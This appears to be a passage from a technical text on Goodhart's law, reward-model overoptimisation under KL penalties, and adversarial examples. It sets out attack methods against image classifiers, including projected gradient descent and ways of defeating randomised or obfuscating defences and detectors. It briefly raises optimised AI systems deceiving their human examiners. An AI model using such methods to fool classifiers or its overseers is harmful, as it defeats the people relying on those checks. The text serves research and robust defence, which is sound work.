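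They warn, based on these results, that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of r = 0.99, this means keeping at least 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The warning is appropriate when the error follows a power law and the target is bounded, but it is far too strict for normal distributions. Even in one of their own examples where both quantities follow power laws, the decline begins only when selecting about the top four-millionth of candidates.

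### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

A common safeguard in training language models is to subtract from the proxy score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The score comes from a *reward model*, a second program trained to predict which answers people prefer. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty is unreliable if the error in the score is heavy-tailed, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but practically no improvement in the target.

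Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that errors above one million have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸. An optimiser that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average score, because 10⁻⁵ × 10⁶ = 10. The KL divergence is only about 10⁻⁵ × ln(10⁻⁵/10⁻¹⁸), or 0.0003, and it would be smaller still if the optimiser got the same gain from larger, rarer errors. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 10, however large the errors. The KL divergence is small in the first case because it uses the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rises. The χ² divergence, which uses the factor itself, would be about 10⁸.

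The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow as the penalty weakens. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the target rise without limit. Under slightly stronger conditions, the results differ between heavy and light tails in the same way when the penalty is replaced by a rule that accepts only scores above a threshold.

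To find out which case applied in practice, they examined two open reward models of the time, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores for the chat model's texts looked close to a bell curve, as did the small model's scores for random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

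Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring strings directly. The best string scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average. Because it was so improbable, producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35, yet would raise the average score by only about 0.02. By the formula given earlier, keeping the best of about 1.7 million ordinary samples would require the same divergence.

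These results are consistent with light tails, but the search covered a minute part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so better methods might find higher scores. The measurements also cannot show whether the target and the error are independent, because nobody could observe them separately, only the combined score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the two are not independent, because other researchers who optimised reward models heavily had seen the target decline.

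### When the error depends on the target

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They find that if target and error are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error, the target still rises without limit as selection gets stronger, even though the correlation among the top candidates goes to zero. They call this case benign. It generalizes the last column of the table, since the average target is still r times the average proxy when both are measured in standard deviations.

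Their summary states more broadly that dependence between the target and the error does not change the outcome when both have light tails. The proof covers only joint normality, and a footnote by Kwa and colleagues gives a counterexample to the broader statement. In the counterexample, the target is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the target lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of the target. Very high scores then come almost entirely from inputs with targets between −1 and 1, because a large error is much more likely than an equally large target. The footnote gives 0 as the limit of the average target. The limit should be 1, because the highest scores come mostly from targets near the top of that range, but with either value, selection does not raise the average target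 indefinitely.

Selection becomes harmful if the noisy range in the example runs from −2 to −1 instead. The correlation between proxy and target is then 0.80, and every tail is still light. One input in 1,800 scores above 4, but about 94% of these inputs come from the noisy range, and the target averages almost one standard deviation below its ordinary level among them. Something similar could happen wherever bad cases are harder to measure than good ones, for example if failing firms keep less reliable accounts.

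Dependence can also make heavy tails worse. In the failure case that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, the target has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1, and low targets tend to come with large errors. Selection drives the average target to 0. Surprisingly, it does so faster when the power-law tail of the error is lighter, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a low target. When the error exceeds ten times its minimum, the average target is 1/100 for one tail and 1/10,000 for a lighter one.

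El-Mhamdi and Hoang build a case in which selection drives the average value of the target to minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, but its tail is slightly thicker where the target is lower. Comparing the average and variance of the errors on good and bad inputs would show no difference.

### Extremes that stay together

For jointly normal quantities, the overlap between the top inputs by proxy and the top inputs by target shrinks as the cutoff gets stricter. With a correlation of 0.9, about 54% of the inputs in the top 1% by proxy are also in the top 1% by target. For the top millionth the figure is about 26%, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the best input by proxy is still far above average on the target, so an optimiser that selects by proxy misses the best result but keeps most of the gain.

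The highest values of two correlated quantities can also occur together. The number of emergency calls during a flood and the cost of the damage both depend on the size of the flood, and the largest floods are many times larger than ordinary ones. In those floods, size outweighs everything else that affects the two numbers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a version of this in which target and error both follow power laws. If the target has the thicker tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1. One extreme may also help cause another, as when a firm's profits in one market pay for its entry into the next.

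This is a reason to examine how high scores arise before predicting the effect of selection. A shared cause offers little protection against an adversary, however, because it explains only the high scores that occur under P. For example, someone with an automatic dialler can generate more emergency calls than a flood would, without damaging any houses.

### Do the theorems set a limit on optimisation?

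Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use the tail theorems to argue for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They assume that a training objective never captures exactly what the developers want, and that training never satisfies even that objective exactly. The theorems show that some such discrepancies become harmful under strong optimisation. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can determine the tail of the discrepancy or find the point where optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that developers need to set the limit in advance, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

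The premise is sound, but the theorems support a much weaker claim than the conclusion. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results cover only particular families of distributions. They still consider the strong form a plausible default, because the objective leaves many respects open and the discrepancy can grow in any of them. However, the number of open respects does not determine the shape of the tail. The sum of many small, independent errors roughly follows a bell curve, which is the favourable case, but a single heavy-tailed error can dominate the total. Which case applies to a given system is an empirical question.

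The theorems also do not establish how much optimisation is too much. With a correlation of 0.9 and a normal proxy, a developer who relied only on the guaranteed gain would stop at the best of eight candidates, while one who knew that the proxy and target were jointly normal would never need to stop. Because the correlation is the same in both cases, setting a limit between these extremes requires further evidence about the target at high proxy scores.

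Such evidence is often available even when nobody can express the goal as a formula. A teacher who distrusts the highest marks can question the pupils who earned them at length, and a developer can have people examine the highest-scoring outputs during optimisation and stop it when those outputs get worse. This finds the turning point only after the system has passed it, which is acceptable when the damage is small and reversible. It fails if the optimised system can also deceive the examiners, or if the first serious failure is permanent. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with permanent loss of control over AI systems, for which a limit set in advance may be prudent. The argument for such a limit depends on how bad and how likely that failure would be, and the tail theorems do not estimate either.

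## Why exceptions can lie close to typical inputs

A correlation can hold even when the target is very bad on rare inputs, and it does not show where those inputs are. They could all be as strange as random static, but in image recognition many look almost identical to ordinary photographs. A program that correctly recognises a panda may call the same photograph something else after changes too small for a person to see. Researchers call such an altered input an *adversarial example*. Here the program's answer is the proxy, the true class is the target, and the altered photograph is an exception. Geometry partly explains why exceptions lie so close to ordinary photographs, as does the way classifiers add up many weak correlations.

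### A flat boundary in many dimensions

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1, one for each of three colours at each pixel, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the surface between two regions is a *decision boundary*.

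Suppose the boundary near a correctly classified image is flat, and everything beyond it is an error. Now add random noise, drawing the change to each number independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single number, which also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. Let d be the distance to the boundary, μ the share of noisy copies that cross it, and Φ(z) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then μ = Φ(−d/σ), and so

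d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The noise is much longer, about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39, because it changes all 150,528 numbers in the image. An adversary who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 167 times shorter than the noise. If that change is spread evenly over the image, it alters each number by 0.0006, less than a sixth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

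The boundary moves away slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing errors ten-million-fold, from one in a hundred noisy copies to one in a billion, increases the distance to the boundary to 0.60, which makes the shortest successful attack only 2.6 times longer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the formula on several neural networks. Some were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and others on ImageNet, a larger collection with more detailed images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified input by following the network's gradient, the direction in which its error grows fastest. Most results were close to the formula's prediction.

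The formula predicts the rough size of the distance better than its exact value. With noise of σ = 0.08, one network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any error found an image at 0.024 that the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary there were also flat, the network would classify 38% of noisy copies as indris, but the paper does not give the actual share.

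The link between errors in noise and vulnerability to attack also held when Ford and colleagues changed the training. Training on noisy images or on adversarial examples reduced errors in noise and moved the nearest errors further away. Several published defences had only made errors harder for a gradient search to find, and these did not reduce errors in noise.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

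Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, so *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with a known distribution. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones, so by the rule of three its error rate was below about 1.5 in ten million. A search for errors then moved along the surface of a sphere, so that every candidate was a legitimate input with a known label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest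 two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Rare errors can be this close to nearly every point because almost all of a sphere's surface lies near the equator in many dimensions, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. On the inner sphere, the height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045. Errors are furthest from other points on average when they form a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of about 0.10, which is also roughly the average distance to it from a random point.

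Gilmer and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every classifier on this task. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n in n dimensions. With an error rate of one in a billion, the limit in 500 dimensions is still only 0.27. They also trained sixty networks of three designs, and wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to the limit.

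The limit does not apply to a classifier without errors, and one of the three designs could achieve that. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. It classifies every point correctly exactly when each coefficient α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in this range. After training on only one million, well over half were outside it, yet 20 million random tests again found no error, and the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. On a random point, coefficients that are too high offset others that are too low. An adversary can instead choose a point on the inner sphere that lies along one axis with a coefficient above 1, where nothing offsets the mistake.

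Gilmer and colleagues started this network from a perfect solution, with every coefficient in range. Further ordinary training lowered its average loss (the penalty that training minimises), but exceptions appeared within 1,000 steps.

A classifier based on distances between points may avoid the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that such a classifier would be nearly perfect and would also withstand attack. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r × √2 apart. If the classifier links every pair of points separated by no more than a distance slightly above √2, the points on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, form one large cluster, while those on the outer sphere remain isolated.

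### Which results need a flat boundary or bell-curve noise

The formula for the distance from a clean image to the nearest error assumes that the boundary is flat. A classifier could instead err only on images more than 38.96 away from the original. With σ = 0.1, the length of the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.07, and about 1% of noisy copies lie beyond that distance. The error rate in noise is the same as before, but the nearest error is now about 39 away from the original instead of 0.23.

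The noisy copies themselves require no assumption about the boundary. If a share μ of them are errors, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example just given, half of them lie within about 0.16, inside the limit of 0.23. The theorem requires bell-curve noise and gives no guarantee for the clean image. Ford and colleagues measured five networks and found that the distances from noisy images to errors were close to the theorem's bound.

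The theorem for spheres depends on points being spread evenly in all directions, but real images are not spread this way. Handwritten digits from the MNIST collection vary mostly along a few directions, so errors could be concentrated at the far end of one of them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed such a set of errors, which covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the data would therefore have allowed a classifier of similar accuracy to have errors about five times as far away.

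MNIST is also an exception to the link between robustness to noise and robustness to attack. One network trained to resist small changes to the digits was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3). It had apparently learned to turn each grey value into black or white before classifying the digit, which removes small changes but does not help against large ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

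### Adding up ten thousand weak correlations

Geometry relates how close errors lie to typical inputs to how often they occur, but it does not explain why a classifier relies on patterns that are so easy to alter. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers a simple model of this. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and many features that are only very weakly related to y.

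Suppose the label y is either 1 or −1, and 10,000 features are each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0.03 × y and standard deviation 1. One feature has a correlation of 0.03 with the label and predicts it correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all the features has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The average has a correlation of 0.95 with the label.

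An adversary now shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label. Each shift is a small fraction of that feature's ordinary variation, but together they change the mean of the average to −0.03 × y. The average's correlation with the label is then −0.95, and the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, moving the average by only about 0.0006.

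This model also has a flat boundary, the surface on which the average is zero. A typical input is a distance of 3 from it, while the random part of the features has a length of about 100. The argument depends little on the features being normally distributed, because a shift moves the mean of any distribution by the same amount. The features' independence matters much more. If every pair of features had a correlation of just 0.01 for a given label, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.1, and its sign would be right only 62% of the time. Averaging would then give the classifier little accuracy for an adversary to remove.

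Tsipras and colleagues add one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time and that the adversary cannot reverse. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. But any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs can be right on at most 19% of attacked ones, because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct then looks like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of all ordinary ones. A classifier with a total error rate of 1% can misjudge at most a fifth of them, so it gives the wrong answer on most of the attacked inputs that look like them. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution.

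### A training set whose labels look wrong

The weak-features model shows that real correlations could cause adversarial examples, but not that they do so in photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for evidence that they do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robust* if that correlation survives the worst change the adversary is allowed to make. If the correlation doesn't survive, the useful feature is *non-robust*. A dog's ears might be a robust feature, while a non-robust one could be a faint pattern across many pixels that means nothing to a person.

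Their main experiment turned adversarial examples into training data.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one in the list.
3. They altered the image by a distance of at most 0.5, so that the classifier assigned it to the new class.
4. They stored the altered image with the new class as its label. A person would see, for example, a dog with the label "frog".
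5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new classifier was right on 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when the new classes were random and 43.7% when they followed the fixed rule, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training. On a newer CIFAR-10 test set, which guards against tuning to the old one, the classifiers still scored 55% and 44%.

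A second classifier could not have learned to recognise unaltered images from alterations that only exploited quirks of the first, so the patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs and correlate there with the correct class. Some of the 63.3% might still come from visible traces of the new class that the alterations introduced. The fixed rule makes this explanation much less plausible, because it consistently pairs what people see in the training images with the wrong label. A classifier that had learned to call dogs "frogs" from their visible shape would also mislabel the dogs in the test images.

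Ilyas and colleagues got that result in a control experiment, which repeated the fixed-rule procedure but made the alterations with a classifier trained to resist attacks. The new classifier's answers matched the correct labels only 5.8% of the time. They matched the shifted labels 65.5% of the time, compared with only 16.2% under the original procedure.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also reports the reverse experiment, in which the training images were rebuilt to preserve the features that an attack-resistant classifier used and to make other features uninformative. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on normal test images, and 48.2% when an adversary could alter each test image by up to 0.25. The same training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Since the training method was the same, the choice of training data accounts for a large part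 of the vulnerability.

Useful but fragile patterns also explain why an attack on one classifier often works on another with a different design, since both learn similar patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned more from these images were also more susceptible, when trained normally, to attacks made for the original classifier.

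### Adversarial examples that are plain errors

Preetum Nakkiran argued in a reply that some adversarial examples are just mistakes by the model. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he built adversarial examples designed not to fool other classifiers. A classifier trained on these did not perform well on ordinary images, so the alterations apparently carried no general information about the classes. The adversarial examples for the ellipsoid network in the spheres study are probably also mistakes of this kind. The task treats all directions alike, so nothing in the data justified giving one axis a much larger coefficient than another.

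Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds exist, and neither experiment measures how common each is. The difference matters for repair because better fitting may remove a plain error without reducing ordinary accuracy, as 50 million training points did for the ellipsoid network, while giving up a real correlation can reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues' attack-resistant classifier scored 90.8% on unaltered images, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary one. Such a loss is not inevitable, since they also describe a distribution on which ordinary training picks up a fragile feature even though a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

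### Attack success and failure under random noise

Although the flat-boundary formula connects noise with attacks, a successful attack does not necessarily mean that a classifier often fails under small random changes. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) compared attacks with random changes of the same size on ImageNet. Even with as many as 700,000 random changes per image, the share of images with at least one failure was far below the attacks' success rate, except when the allowed changes were large.

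Rossolini also tested noise biased towards the attack's direction. The method adds a vector of length κ in that direction to bell-curve noise, then rescales the sum to the size of the attack. The reference value for κ is about 20 for these images, the fourth root of their number of dimensions. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. A limit of 4/255 applies to the change in each number in the image, and a length of 1 refers to the distance defined above.

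| Attack | Success, limit 4/255 | Failure in leaning noise | Success, length 1 | Failure in leaning noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 92.9% | 9.4% | 80.1% | 11.7% |
| Twenty gradient steps | 100% | 1.5% | 99.9% | 5.3% |
| Rossolini's attack, which averages over nearby directions | 99.0% | 10.6% | 95.7% | 12.8% |

The twenty-step attack succeeds most often, but changes near the ones it finds usually don't cause an error. The exceptions it finds therefore lie in a narrow region, which a worst-case search can find. The comparison at 4/255 exaggerates the gap somewhat because it matches only the largest change to any single number. Most changes in bell-curve noise are much smaller than the largest, so the noise is usually several times shorter overall than the attack. The comparison at length 1 avoids this problem.

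Rossolini treats κ = 20 as still close to random noise, partly because the images that fail under it tend to be those that fail under ordinary noise. But this noise is tilted about 3 degrees towards the attack, which would almost never happen by chance. The angle between a random direction and the attack varies around 90 degrees with a standard deviation of only 0.15 degrees. Since failures become more common as κ grows, failure rates under truly random noise are probably lower than those in the table.

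These results are compatible with those of Ford and colleagues. Their noise was far longer than the attacks they compared it with, and by the flat-boundary formula, noise only as long as the shortest successful attack would almost never cause an error. A successful attack therefore shows that an exception exists within the allowed distance and can be found, but the failure rate under noise has to be measured separately.

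The classifier's confidence also predicted failures under noise better than failures under attack. With κ = 5, the images that failed most often were mainly those labelled with low confidence. From about κ = 50, many images labelled with high confidence failed as well.

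## Adversarial tests of image and text classifiers

A search that follows a classifier's gradient can find exceptions that hundreds of thousands of random changes to the same image would miss. *Adversarial testing* uses such searches to look for failures. Each test has a *threat model*, which states what the adversary may change, what it knows and what resources it has. The usual threat model for images lets the adversary change every number in the image by up to ε and read the whole classifier, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

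*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can try every change, so researchers report the share it still gets right under the strongest attack they know. This figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack could find more errors.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It searches for an altered image x′ that maximizes the loss L(x′, y), where y is the correct class. No pixel value in x′ may differ from the original by more than ε. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. This loss is 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

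1. Start from a random point in the allowed range, with each number in the image shifted by a random amount of at most ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which tells for each number whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed range. Any number more than ε from its original value returns to the limit, and so does any number below 0 or above 1.
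5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the classifier makes an error or the budget of steps runs out.
6. If there is still no error, restart from another random point.

In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α × sign(∇L(xₖ, y))).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. Since the limit applies to each number separately, the adversary raises the loss most by moving every number the full step, which adds about α times the sum of the absolute slopes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the usual limit on the change to each is 8/255, or eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file. With steps of 2/255, a number that starts at its original value reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction.

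Restarts matter because the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current point. A run can end where every small change lowers the loss, even though the classifier gets another input in the range wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that repeating an attack often reduces measured accuracy by ten percentage points or more. They attacked one classifier by targeting each of the nine wrong classes five times, with 100 steps per run, which takes up to 4,500 gradient computations per image.

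### Searching with less information

An adversary who cannot read the weights can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the classifier's scores. Doing this for each number in a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries per gradient. Using random directions instead takes fewer queries but gives a noisier estimate. If the classifier returns only a label, the adversary can start from an image that gets the wrong label, such as a photograph of another class, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. According to Tramèr and colleagues, label-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run long enough.

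A transfer attack needs no queries to the target classifier until the final attempt. The adversary trains a substitute classifier, attacks it with projected gradient descent (PGD) and submits the resulting images to the target. This can work because classifiers share fragile patterns, but two networks of the same design can differ a good deal internally. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

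| Search | What the adversary needs | Main cost | Main weakness as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | The design and weights | One gradient per step | Fails when the gradient is misleading |
| Queries for scores | The score of each class | Thousands of queries or more per image | Noisy when the classifier is random |
| Queries for labels | The final answer | Many queries per image | Slow, so testers may stop too early |
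| Transfer | Similar data or a similar model | Training a substitute | Misses many exceptions |
| Human testers | Answers and an understanding of the task | Working time | Few attempts, which depend on skill |

### Defences that hide exceptions from the search

An attack may fail only because its search was poor, and some defences make the search fail without removing any exceptions. *Thermometer encoding*, for instance, gives the classifier each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most tiny changes in brightness don't change this code, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though there are still misclassified images a few brightness levels away.

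*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Their developers claimed, without proof, that the defences could withstand an adversary with full access. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Some of these used steps without a useful slope, some used random numbers that made each gradient different, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers reported that their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

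The attack on thermometer encoding ran the real encoding to get the classifier's answer but computed the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function with roughly the same values. At a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), it reduced accuracy to 0%, while the designers' own attack had left accuracy at 50%.

Attacking defences that use randomness required a different method, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. One such defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack over all the possible draws as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of draws at each step. This reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

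Monier and Rabin proved that secret random draws protect the Miller-Rabin test, but nobody had proved anything similar for the image defences, where random draws failed. A single altered image could fool the classifier under practically every draw, and an attacker can search for one by averaging the gradient over many draws.

Randomising a classifier can itself cause errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised classifier of handwritten digits misread unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an adversary who submits the same unaltered image 45 times has a 90% chance of at least one error.

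### Thirteen defences that had passed tougher tests

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Hardly any papers on defences included a test against one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from three major conferences. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas and reported on every one they chose. All thirteen did worse than their designers had claimed, and in twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

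The table lists results from both studies for which the claimed and the remaining accuracy are comparable. The limit is about 8/255 except for the diverse ensemble, where it is 0.01. All results are for CIFAR-10 apart from those for random resizing, which are for ImageNet.

| Defence | Re-tested by | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
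| "Purifying" each image with a generative model | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | Athalye and colleagues | 32.8% | 0% |
| Keeping only the largest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes across several networks | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | Below 5% |
| Ensemble trained to be diverse | Tramèr and colleagues | 48.4% | 0% |
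| Mixing each image with others | Tramèr and colleagues | About 57% | 43.9% |
| One attack-resistant detector per class | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

The network reached 43.9% on mixed images, just above the 42.5% it reached without mixing, so nearly all the remaining robustness came from its training.

Much of the gap for the diverse ensemble arose because its designers had searched too little for adversarial inputs, using several closely related attacks with only ten steps each. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%, but further steps made no difference. Running the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%. The researchers then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it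 lowered accuracy to 0%.

A different mistake undermined a defence that tried to detect altered images rather than classify them correctly. The detector added noise to each image and checked whether the classifier's scores shifted more than usual. This worked on the attacks of the time. Attacks that minimise the change to an image stop right next to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the classifier's answer, and attacks that maximise the loss produce wrong answers with unusually high confidence. The designers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of altered images.

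Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to make the altered image produce the same scores as an ordinary photograph from another class. Once they also averaged over the noise, the classifier was wrong every time and the detector flagged none of the altered images, even though it always rejects a few ordinary images by mistake. The link between odd scores and tampering was a correlation observed in a sample of earlier attacks, before any attacker had a reason to break it.

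The attacks in this second study were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and used only known techniques. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences.

### Checks on the test itself

If two adversaries both search well, the one with more freedom does at least as well as the other, so the results can reveal some search failures. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that follow from this principle.

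- One large step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- Random sampling finds errors where the gradient search finds none.
- Raising the limit ε does not raise the success rate.
- An attack without any limit succeeds less than 100% of the time, although it could replace the image with a photograph of something else.

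The published results for the defence with error-correcting codes showed nearly 40% accuracy when an adversary could change each pixel's brightness by up to 0.5. An adversary with that limit can turn every image into the same uniform grey, since no brightness value between 0 and 1 is further than 0.5 from the middle. A classifier has to give all these grey images the same answer, so it can be right on at most 10% of a balanced test with ten classes. The published attack had therefore failed. It failed because a chain of exponentials and logarithms made the gradient numerically unstable, and attacks succeeded once the chain was removed.

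Any of the five signs proves that something is wrong with the search, but a search can be flawed without showing any of them. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise the habit of treating the list as sufficient, because it misses some defences that work mainly by obscuring the gradient.

A sound test therefore also has to add steps and restarts until the result stops changing, average over any randomness, and attack the whole system, including whatever processes the image first. The attack's loss has to measure progress towards an actual error. One attack on the detectors in the table was designed to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do that by raising every score equally, which would leave the answer unchanged.

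The tester should also combine attacks image by image. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on half the images, but on different halves. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but an adversary who picks the right attack for each image reduces it to zero.

### Adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues could not overturn the claims of two of the nine defences, and both used *adversarial training*, which means training on altered images with their correct labels. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss that an adversary can cause:

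min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here δ is the change to the image, the limit applies to each of its numbers, and E is the average over training images. The adversary chooses δ to reach the inner maximum, and the trainer chooses the weights to reach the outer minimum. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With seven PGD steps, each adjustment takes roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

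PGD may miss the worst change, so the loss that training minimises may be much smaller than the true maximum. Training can then reduce this loss by making errors harder for PGD to find. This probably explains the result for thermometer encoding, whose designers had trained their network against a weak attack. The network kept 80% accuracy against that attack but only 30% against the better one, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. A defence that deleted random pixels and reconstructed them also did worse than adversarial training alone. It kept 32% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%.

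Adversarial training also covers only the kinds of changes that the trainer allows. A network trained against small changes to every pixel value has limited protection against an adversary under a different constraint, such as a cap on how many pixels it may replace.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers. It tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, and also records the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained with another attack. The table gives the leading results, with two older or undefended networks for comparison. The CIFAR-10 figures at 8/255 come from the ranking as of April 2026.

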